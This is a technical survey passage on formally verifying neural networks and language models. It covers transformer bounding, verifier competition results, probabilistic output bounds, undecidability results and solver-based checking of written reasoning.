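A ReLU network combines uncertain quantities only by adding them with fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies them together. The query and the key both depend on the input, so a verifier must derive a range for their product from the range of each.

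Take one query and two keys with 64 entries each, and suppose that every entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product of entries lies between 0.81 and 1.21. After adding up 64 of them and dividing by √64, as transformers usually do, each score lies between 6.48 and 9.68. The softmax function turns two scores s₁ and s₂ into a weight for the first token:

1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

The interval bounds place this weight between 4% and 96%. The true range is narrower, 15% to 85%, because both scores use the same query and the bounds don't account for that. Even the true range is wide, although no entry differs from 1 by more than 10%.

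Attention then multiplies these weights by the value vectors. If both tokens have the value 10, the result is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval bounds treat the weights as independent and give a range from 0.8 to 19.2.

Normalisation is also difficult to bound. Most transformers divide each vector by a measure of its own spread, and if the bounds allow that spread to be close to zero, the range of the quotient becomes very large.

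These errors grow with depth because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the one before. For example, a layer might replace the pair (u, v) with ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2). Applying this layer twice returns the original pair but doubles the width of the interval bounds. After 24 such layers, the bounds are 4,096 times too wide. Linear bounds avoid this error because these layers are linear. But they need a new approximation for each undecided ReLU, product and softmax, and later layers can magnify the error from each approximation.

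Shi, Zhang and colleagues adapted linear bounds to these operations in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), and Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues adapted zonotopes in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). Both groups worked with small text classifiers. Solvers have had trouble with the same operations. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report that the verifier Marabou was unsound on two small vision transformers. The commercial optimiser it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

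### The size of verified networks

VNN-COMP, the competition in which this error came to light, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track of 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A verifier called Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

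The table shows six of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| ViT (image classification, transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
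| cGAN (image generation, some transformers) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes on average | 95% |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify. Some of the 18 properties for VGGNet16 let only one pixel change, and a small change to one pixel may leave few neurons undecided. The cGAN networks have many parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges into small pieces. The difficulty of a problem depends on how much uncertainty spreads through the network, and the parameter count is only a rough guide to this.

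ViT is the only set in the table that consists entirely of transformers. Its two networks have two or three layers and three attention heads. The designers made them unusually small because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced the usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers once training is over. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255. The designers removed the problems that a basic linear-bound method could solve, so α,β-CROWN would succeed more often on ordinary images than its 61.5% here.

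Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, but this result is hard to assess because the designers had also removed the images they could find counterexamples for. They warn that the set may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and received ten penalties for incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

The competition has no independent check on proofs. If a verifier reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it and check whether the output breaks the property. If it reports a proof, they rely on the other tools to find any counterexample. They also include problems with known answers. One set uses networks built from logical formulas, where each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be true. Another set has counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods, and even α,β-CROWN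 got one of the problems in this second set wrong. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 900,000 times as many as the larger ViT network. It also has dozens of transformer blocks, each of which adds the kinds of error described above.

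### Robustness and reasoning

A larger verifier would not be enough to settle questions about reasoning, because most of the properties in the competition's image problems concern robustness. They say that the label stays the same throughout a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs x′ within a fixed distance of a given input x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This requirement is sensible for images, since a tiny change in every pixel should not change the classification from dog to cat. For a language model, the ball surrounds the vectors that represent the tokens of a prompt, and nearly all the points in it correspond to no text. Rewording the prompt usually moves it far outside the ball. It may also change the number of tokens, and then the distance between the two prompts is undefined.

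More importantly, reasoning requires the answer to change when the problem does. In Ann's apples example, the right answer rises from 7 to 15 if she has 5 boxes instead of 3. A network that answers 7 to every prompt is robust in every ball, so a robustness proof around Ann's prompt would not distinguish it from a network that can do arithmetic. A specification for arithmetic has to relate the output to the numbers in the prompt, as the behaviour claim a × b − c does.

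Verifiers can also check a network on a set of paraphrases, as in the safeNLP problems in the table. There, a language model turns sentences into vectors, and a small network is trained to classify the vectors, for instance to recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. Each sentence is reworded in several ways, and the smallest box is drawn around the resulting vectors. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

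Such a proof covers the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, but not the language model that produced the vectors. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence.

### Bounds on a language model's output

A different method can produce guarantees for models with billions of parameters. Each guarantee covers a single prompt rather than many inputs, and concerns how likely the model is to give an acceptable response. The verifier needs no bounds on the network's internal values, because it can run the network and read the probability of each next token.

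*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. The user supplies an oracle, a program that labels any complete response as acceptable or unacceptable. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses in which each branch is a token, and the probability of a sequence is the product of the token probabilities along its path. It repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is complete, the oracle labels it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

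Suppose a model has to answer the apple question with just a number, and the oracle accepts only "7". The first run gives "7" a probability of 0.80, "12" a probability of 0.15, and all other tokens 0.05 together. BEAVER continues from "7" and finds that the model stops there with probability 0.95. The complete response "7" therefore has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the oracle accepts it. BEAVER then continues from "12", where the model stops with probability 0.90. This response has probability 0.135, and the oracle rejects it. After three runs, the probability of an acceptable response must be between

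0.76 and 1 − 0.135 = 0.865

The gap of 0.105 is the total probability of the sequences still unresolved. These bounds are deterministic because they involve no random sampling, and they are correct whenever the user stops the search. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that extends one sequence per run can resolve all sequences above a given probability in fewer runs than BEAVER. A sequence never becomes more probable as it grows, so any such method has to extend every incomplete sequence above that probability, and BEAVER extends only those.

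The BEAVER experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to elicit leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER could prove that the probability of an acceptable response was below 90%, and as safe if it could prove that the probability was at least 90%. For Llama 3.3 70B, 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky, one was safe and 20 were undecided. With the same limit on runs, a method that draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones proved only 34 prompts risky. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

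The main limitation is response length. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, the most likely 32-token response has a probability of 72%, but the most likely 1,000-token response has only 0.004%. The remaining probability is spread over a vast number of other texts. Models often write reasoning at least this long, and the bounds for such responses would usually stay close to 0 and 1.

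The guarantee also depends on the oracle, which for toxicity was a neural network. The bounds are on the probability that the model produces text this classifier accepts, and they remain correct in that sense even if the classifier mislabels a response. They apply to one prompt and to random sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities, so a system that samples differently needs a new analysis.

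Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful responses. To find them quickly, they average the model's activations for harmful and for harmless example responses, and push the model in the direction of the difference, which makes harmful text more likely. They compute the probability of each branch with the original model, and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find to get a lower bound on the probability of harm. A badly chosen direction makes the search less productive but doesn't make the bound wrong. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, the method can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe.

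### Statistical certificates

Some certificates for language models come from random samples. These certificates cover many prompts and responses of any length, but they can be wrong. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) bound the probability that a model correctly answers a prompt drawn from a specified distribution. They first presented the approach in *QuaCer-C* (2024). A program generates the prompts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which an edge might connect a drug to a disease it treats. The program can also add distracting text and replace words with synonyms.

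*Lumos* (2025) gives a full specification of this kind for medical questions. The program picks a drug at random, then one disease the drug treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it. It generates a multiple-choice question about which drug fits both descriptions, listing the correct drug and three others in random order. The model answers 1,000 such questions.

The bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a probability from independent trials. It finds the lowest and highest success rates at which the observed number of correct answers would not be too surprising. If the model gets 900 of the 1,000 questions right, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%.

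At least 95% of intervals produced in this way are guaranteed to contain the true rate, but any particular interval might not. Chaudhary and colleagues call their certificates formal, but their theorem is about the sampling procedure and does not prove that the model meets the stated success rate. BEAVER's bounds, by contrast, are proved for the model itself. The certified rate is also an average over the prompts that the program generates, so a model with a 90% success rate could fail on every question about one disease, and its success rate on questions from real patients could be different.

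Sampling is particularly weak for rare events. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt with the model's randomness set low, and none was harmful, so the lower bound on the probability of harm was zero, whatever the true probability was. With more randomness, they found four harmful responses, and the bounds jumped each time one appeared. Their search of the tree can find such responses directly and add up their probabilities.

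Wadhwa and colleagues combine deterministic and statistical guarantees. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests with adversarial instructions, analysed each with BEAVER, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. For every model they tested, at least 42% of the email prompts in the set were risky, with 95% confidence.

They used a similar combination to study written reasoning, which is too long for BEAVER to cover in full. For each task, they sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts from two reasoning models, then bounded the probability of an unacceptable final answer given each text. In some of the texts for the coding task, the model had drafted code that passed the security check. BEAVER proved that the final answer had a more than 10% chance of failing the same check after 22% of these texts for one model and 49% for the other.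 On the toxicity task, the corresponding figures for texts in which the model had decided to refuse were 5.8% and 3.0%. The bounds for each text are certain, but the percentages come from samples for ten prompts per task, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

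## Which questions about transformers can no algorithm answer, or none answer fast?

The competition verifiers struggled with transformers of two or three layers. Better engineering may let verifiers handle more layers, but part of the difficulty comes from what transformers can compute, and any verifier would face it.

An architecture's expressivity is the set of computations it can represent with some choice of weights. Greater expressivity makes verification harder because a verifier has to handle every network the architecture can represent. Suppose one of these networks checks proposed solutions to a puzzle and outputs "yes" exactly when the solution is correct. Determining whether the network ever outputs "yes" then amounts to determining whether the puzzle has a solution. Verification is therefore at least as hard as the hardest puzzle whose solutions the architecture can check.

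### Undecidable questions

A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer it for all programs.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that it is also undecidable whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text at all. An encoder reads a whole text and returns a verdict, such as "spam", instead of writing a continuation. A verifier has to solve the same problem when it looks for a counterexample, which is a text that the network accepts but should reject.

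The proof turns a tiling puzzle into an encoder. The puzzle consists of a finite set of tile types, rules for which tiles may be neighbours in a row or a column, a required first tile and a required last tile. The player must lay a triangle with one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on, and may stop after any number of rows. The rules can force each row to describe a program's memory one step later than the row above does. A valid triangle then exists exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary such puzzle has a solution.

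A text can list the tiles of a triangle row by row, and four transformer layers are enough to check it:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
2. The third layer uses attention to fetch each tile's neighbours, and a feed-forward network checks the rules. Counting from zero, the tile below position k in row i is at position k + i + 1. For example, the tile below position 2, in row 1, is at position 4.
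3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position, and the encoder accepts if every check succeeded.

This encoder accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always determine whether an encoder accepts any text could therefore also determine whether any given tiling puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

These idealised encoders accept texts of any length, and their attention uses hardmax, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax. The result still holds if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the text's length, but Sälzer and colleagues left open whether it holds for softmax.

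Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that no algorithm can decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, even for transformers with two attention layers and no information about word order. Their proof uses the fact that such transformers can evaluate polynomials whose variables are token counts. Multiplying two counts takes only two rounds of averaging. Suppose a text of 10 tokens contains 2 a's and 3 b's. The first attention layer gives every position the share of b's, 0.3. The feed-forward network keeps this value at the a's and writes 0 elsewhere. The second attention layer averages the results and gets 2 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.06, which is 2 × 3 divided by 10². A transformer can therefore accept exactly those texts whose token counts solve a given polynomial equation. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide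 whether any given equation of this kind has a whole-number solution.

### Decidable but slow

Real systems store each number in a fixed number of bits and limit the length of their input. Either restriction makes the question decidable, but it can remain very hard. Computer scientists describe this difficulty with complexity classes:

- **NP** contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size.
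- **NEXPTIME** is the corresponding class in which the check may take exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. It includes all of NEXPTIME.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and none exists for problems that are complete for either of the two larger classes.

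If texts may have at most n tokens, an algorithm can try them all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that the problem is then NP-complete if n itself counts towards the size of the problem, and NEXPTIME-complete if only the number of digits in n counts.

If each value has a fixed number of bits, whether an encoder accepts any text is decidable, even if texts can have any length. Because its values are rounded, the encoder cannot distinguish arbitrarily many texts, so a very long accepted text must contain passages that one could cut without changing the result. If the encoder's position information repeats after a fixed number of tokens, as it often does in practice, an encoder that accepts any text accepts one of at most exponential length. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position information, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

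Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, found an even harder case. In their simplified transformers, which also use fixed precision, attention copies from exactly one position and can be limited to earlier tokens, as in language models. They studied succinctness, or how compactly a type of machine can describe a set of texts. They mainly compared these transformers with finite automata, machines that read a text once from left to right and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in.

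A small transformer can check that a text counts in binary from 0000 to 1111. At the end of each number, attention retrieves the previous number, and the network checks that the new one is larger by 1. The shortest text that passes contains 16 numbers. With n bits instead of four, the transformer is only moderately larger, but the shortest passing text contains 2ⁿ numbers.

The proof then builds a larger counter from this one by attaching a symbol to every number and treating each full count as one row of a table with 2ⁿ columns. Attention can fetch the most recent symbol with the same number, which is the symbol directly above in the table, so the rows can record the successive memory states of a computer with 2ⁿ memory cells. That computer can count to about 2^(2ⁿ), or about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10, and the shortest accepted text is at least that long. An automaton that accepts anything accepts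 some text no longer than its number of states, so an automaton for the same set of texts would need about 10³⁰⁸ states.

Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any text is therefore EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. Both problems take polynomial time for deterministic finite automata. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformers that cannot encode such large counters, and they found one in which attention always picks the first matching token instead of the most recent one. For this type, the complexity of deciding whether a transformer accepts any text drops to NEXPTIME.

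### Models that write intermediate steps

A transformer takes a fixed number of sequential steps in a single run, but it can take more by writing out its reasoning. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a system is Turing-complete if it can perform every computation a Turing machine can.

Earlier proofs that transformers with written reasoning are Turing-complete relied on hardmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved it for softmax. Softmax attention has trouble finding the exact place where a Turing machine is reading its memory, but it is good at counting. The proof therefore uses counter machines, which store whole numbers, change them by fixed amounts and test whether they are zero. With enough counters, these machines can do everything a Turing machine can. The transformer writes one token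 for every instruction. If it has written "add 1 to counter A" seven times and "subtract 1 from counter A" four times, attention can use these counts to compute that A is 3. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs information about the distance between tokens, without which this construction cannot even recognise palindromes.

The network can be small compared with the length of the computation. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), simulating t steps of a Turing machine takes a number of tokens proportional to t plus the input length, while the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps.

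Turing-completeness makes Rice's theorem relevant. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. If models may write without limit, no algorithm can decide for all of them whether a model ever gives a forbidden answer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not apply to properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. The theorem also does not prevent checking a particular argument after a model has written it, because that argument is a finite text.

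### Particular models

These theorems all concern the worst case. No algorithm succeeds on every network, but a particular network may still have an easy proof. The proof for the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs took only a few lines. Proving properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet α,β-CROWN solved nearly all the problems in the 2026 competition. A sound verifier may also return "unknown" on the hard cases without contradicting any of the theorems.

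If the prompt and response have a maximum length, exhaustive testing can in principle answer every question about a deployed model. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to test them all. For real models, the number of cases is therefore a more serious obstacle than undecidability. The worst-case theorems leave open whether trained language models have a structure that would let a verifier check many prompts at once.

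One way to obtain such a structure is to study simpler objects. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, verified programs in C-RASP, a small language designed to capture what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program computes counts and truth values at every position of a text. This one checks whether square brackets are balanced:

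- L = the number of "[" so far
- R = the number of "]" so far
- V = (L < R)
- D = (V has never been true) and (L = R)

The program accepts if D is true at the end. For "[]][", L and R both end at 2, but V is true after the third symbol, so the program rejects the text.

The researchers translated such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. The tool Kind2 then tries to prove that a condition holds at every position of every possible text, and returns a counterexample if it finds one. For example, it can prove that two programs are equivalent by showing that their verdicts always agree.

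The main experiments covered 18 sets of strings, such as balanced brackets and strings with more a's than b's. In one task, the system received a correct program and had to find a smaller equivalent. A random search proposed candidates, Kind2 checked them, and each counterexample guided the next search. Within 300 seconds, the system found a program and proved it equivalent in 15 of the 18 cases. For balanced brackets, this took 21 rounds, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of verification. In a harder task, the system had to find a program that fit labelled examples and provably accepted only strings that a partial specification allowed. It succeeded in 11 cases.

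The researchers also tried learning from examples without any proof. One resulting program classified all 200 test strings correctly but misclassified two of the 800 strings used to find it. An equivalence check could expose an error that the test strings did not reveal.

Verifying arbitrary C-RASP programs is undecidable too. Jiang and colleagues also learned their programs from examples rather than extracting them from trained transformers, so their proofs cover only the programs, not any language model. Transformers can also learn some tasks that C-RASP cannot express. For example, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues successfully trained transformers to check whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's.

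### The difficulty of finding circuits

Interpretability gives up on proofs but still faces these problems. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for small circuits in feed-forward networks. Given a network and a number u, the task is to find at most u neurons that produce the network's output when all other neurons are ablated. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, so trying them all is infeasible.

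Deciding whether a network has a circuit within a given size that matches it on a single known input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match on every input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Most computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult here, because it requires ruling out a mismatch on every input. Both problems remain hard when the network has few layers, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

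Some useful questions are easier. An algorithm can quickly find all neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. It can also remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining circuit still produces the original output and contains at least one neuron required for that output. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, because many of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

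They argue that this explains the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. A popular method tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. The circuits it finds can therefore be informative but contain superfluous parts. These circuits can also match the network on the tested inputs but fail on others.

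The results also apply to transformers, at least when researchers search for circuits neuron by neuron, because transformers contain feed-forward networks. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against the idea that trained networks have a structure that makes the search easier than in the worst case.

### Impossibility claims about general AI

Some researchers draw much broader conclusions from the same mathematics. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. Their definitions are unusual:

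- A system is **safe** if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an **AGI** if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A has to determine whether programs always stop. Consider a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs "it stops", the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot output "it stops", because that would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this proof, but A can never give the correct answer, so it is not an AGI.

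Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit T, some program has a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but A needs almost T steps to reach this answer safely. A similar result holds if A may give probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25.

The proofs are valid, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definition of AGI. A system that solved every other problem in mathematics would fail the definition because of one program written to contradict it. A different AI system could judge that program correctly, but it would fail on a program written to contradict it in turn. Humans have the same weakness, since a program could ask a particular person for a verdict and then do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may suffice in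 practice.

Gumbau Mezquita argues for the stronger claim that no algorithm can certify the safety of an AGI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. An AGI here is a Turing-complete system that can rewrite itself without restriction. The argument uses Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's theorem for finite machines. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is the result that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures.

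In the second part, Gumbau Mezquita responds to a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to avoid undecidability by building only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable, but objects that a guarantee for an AGI must cover every finite configuration the system might turn itself into. However, a developer doesn't need an algorithm that works for all possible systems. Designing one system that can be proved safe is enough, and neither theorem rules this out.

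The paper extends Rice's theorem to self-modification. Under certain conditions on how programs change, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will keep a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow. Suppose version k of a program returns the remainder of k divided by 100, whatever the input, and then replaces itself with version k + 1. Its behaviour changes at every step, yet no version returns a number above 99. Despite the theorem, a developer could restrict a system to changes that provably preserve a property. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, so the impossibility is partly a matter of definition.

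## Can a machine check the reasoning that a model writes down?

No algorithm can settle every question about every language model, but a single piece of written reasoning is a finite text. A program can check it once someone has translated it into a formal language. Most systems that do this go through four stages:

1. A language model or a set of simple rules splits the text into steps.
2. A language model translates each step, and the facts it depends on, into formulas.
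3. A solver or a proof assistant checks whether each step follows from those facts and the earlier steps.
4. If a step fails, the system returns the error to the model, which rewrites its reasoning.

Only the checking is formal verification. The translation can turn a sentence into a formula with a different meaning, and the checker cannot detect that error.

### Formalising the apple problem

Ann has 3 boxes of 4 apples and gives away 5. Let t be the number of apples she starts with and r the number she has left. A translation of the problem might contain these facts:

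b = 3, p = 4, g = 5, t = b × p

Suppose the model writes "3 boxes of 4 apples make 12 apples", which becomes t = 12. The program uses a solver to check whether the facts can be true at the same time as the opposite claim, t ≠ 12. They cannot, so the step is valid.

If the model had added 3 and 4 and written "Ann starts with 7 apples", the formula would be t = 7. The solver would find that t = 7 contradicts the facts.

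"Ann has 7 apples left" becomes r = 7. None of the facts includes r, so they are as compatible with r = 100 as with r = 7. The step lacks a premise, r = t − g, meaning that Ann's gift is the only thing that changes her number of apples. With this premise added, r = 7 follows. Human readers fill in such premises without noticing, but a program has to be given them, usually by a language model.

In Lean, the same step could look like this:

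`theorem apples_left (t r : ℕ) (h₁ : t = 12) (h₂ : r = t - 5) : r = 7 := by omega`

Here h₁ and h₂ are the premises, r = 7 is the claim, and omega is a procedure that searches for a proof in whole-number arithmetic. The kernel then checks the proof. The search can fail on harder statements even when they are true, so a missing proof doesn't show that a step is wrong.

### Solvers and missing premises

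*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for missing premises. A language model translates each reasoning step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. The solver Z3 then checks whether the step follows from what the system has already accepted, contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the language model proposes premises from the source text or from common sense, and Z3 checks whether the step follows once they are added. If it still doesn't, the system labels the step "ungrounded".

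In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model writes that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the step follows. Feng and colleagues say the system would report "at most 15" as a contradiction, but this reads too much into their own premise. It sets only a maximum, so Charlie could be 10. To refute the step, the system would also need a minimum, for example that the age is no more than one year below the difference between the current year and the year of birth.

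The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and questions about tax law.

| Task | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall | Passed after one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 60.1% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 33.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 25.2% |

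Without the added premises, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the reasoning passed, so nearly all of the coverage depends on premises that a language model supplied. A second model that judged these premises rejected about one in six of the common-sense ones for tax law. A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic puzzles but weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where accuracy rises by only three points. Feng and colleagues state that their proofs connect formulas to premises and cannot guarantee that the premises or the original text are correct.

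Most of these researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks. The service translates a company's written policy into logical rules, which people can review before a solver checks a chatbot's answers against them. Reusing these rules avoids inventing new premises for every answer, but the checks can only cover questions that the policy addresses.

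### Proving mathematical steps in Lean

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks mathematical reasoning in Lean. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean statement, and a model trained to write proofs tries up to 16 times to prove it. The system records one of four results for each step: the step needed no check, the translation failed, the proof succeeded, or the proof failed. A small network then predicts from the sequence of results whether the final answer is correct. To choose among five solutions, the system combines this prediction with the score from a process reward model, a network that estimates from the text how promising each step is.

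On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 49.1% of the time with a single attempt. Choosing among five attempts with the best reward model raised this to 58.1%, and *Safe* reached 60.0%. Combining two reward models without Lean reached 59.6%, so the formal checks added very little accuracy. They added more for DeepSeekMath, which scored 50.1% without Lean and 52.4% with it.

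This method needs four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model, but it provides proofs of individual steps that people can inspect, which a reward model does not. It still chooses the final answer by statistical prediction.

In a separate test, the proving model succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 statements translated from reasoning about 500 problems. This figure excludes steps that the system failed to translate or did not try to translate, so it is not the share of all steps that Lean can verify.

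### Checking types and calculations

Some systems check less, which makes the translation easier. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 write its solutions to grade-school word problems as small programs in which every number has a type and a unit, such as dollars or a count. A checker tests whether each operation is allowed for those units and whether a path of valid operations leads from the numbers in the question to the answer. For a problem about a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, the program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187.

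All three numbers in this problem are counts, so 6 + 20 = 26 would also pass the unit check. So would 3 + 4 = 7 in Ann's problem. The check can detect when a model adds dollars to apples, but not when it adds counts that it should multiply.

Perrier sampled three solutions for each of 199 problems and took a vote among those that passed the check. Under the strict version of the check, at least one solution passed for 56.3% of the problems. Overall accuracy was 54.3% with the strict version, 69.8% with a looser one, and 19.6% when GPT-5 gave only answers. Solutions that passed the strict check were correct 91.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others, so passing is evidence that a solution is correct. But 63.5% of all the solutions in this comparison were correct, which suggests that much of the gain over 19.6% came from working through the problem rather than from the check.

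*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) divides the checking between programs and a language model. A program recomputes every calculation and tests every constraint that has a formula, such as the rule that a robot never enters a blocked cell. The language model judges deductions written in ordinary language. When the system finds an error, it tells the model which step failed and why, for up to five rounds.

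The system extracts the facts and constraints from the question before it processes the reasoning, because the translating model might otherwise leave out a constraint that the reasoning had broken. Skipping this precaution lowered the success rate on small planning problems from 94.7% to 88.4%, but slightly raised accuracy on questions about family relationships.

With Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, an open reasoning model, *VeryTrace* raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 27 on 30 competition problems. A baseline in which the model writes and answers its own verification questions reached 26. *VeryTrace* helped much more with robot planning, where it raised the success rate from 60% to 89%, compared with 70% for the baseline. For family relationships, both methods reached about 70%, up from 36%. The formal part of the system seems to help most where programs can do much of the checking.

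Llama 3.3 70B improved from 3% to 27% on the competition problems, but some of the improvement may have come from the feedback of the stronger Qwen model, which did the translating and judging.

### Certified answers that are wrong

A system can check every formula correctly and still certify a wrong answer. *ProofSketch* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2025) used 300 puzzles from ProofWriter, the collection that Feng and colleagues also used. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, such as "Bob is kind" and "Kind people are smart", and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

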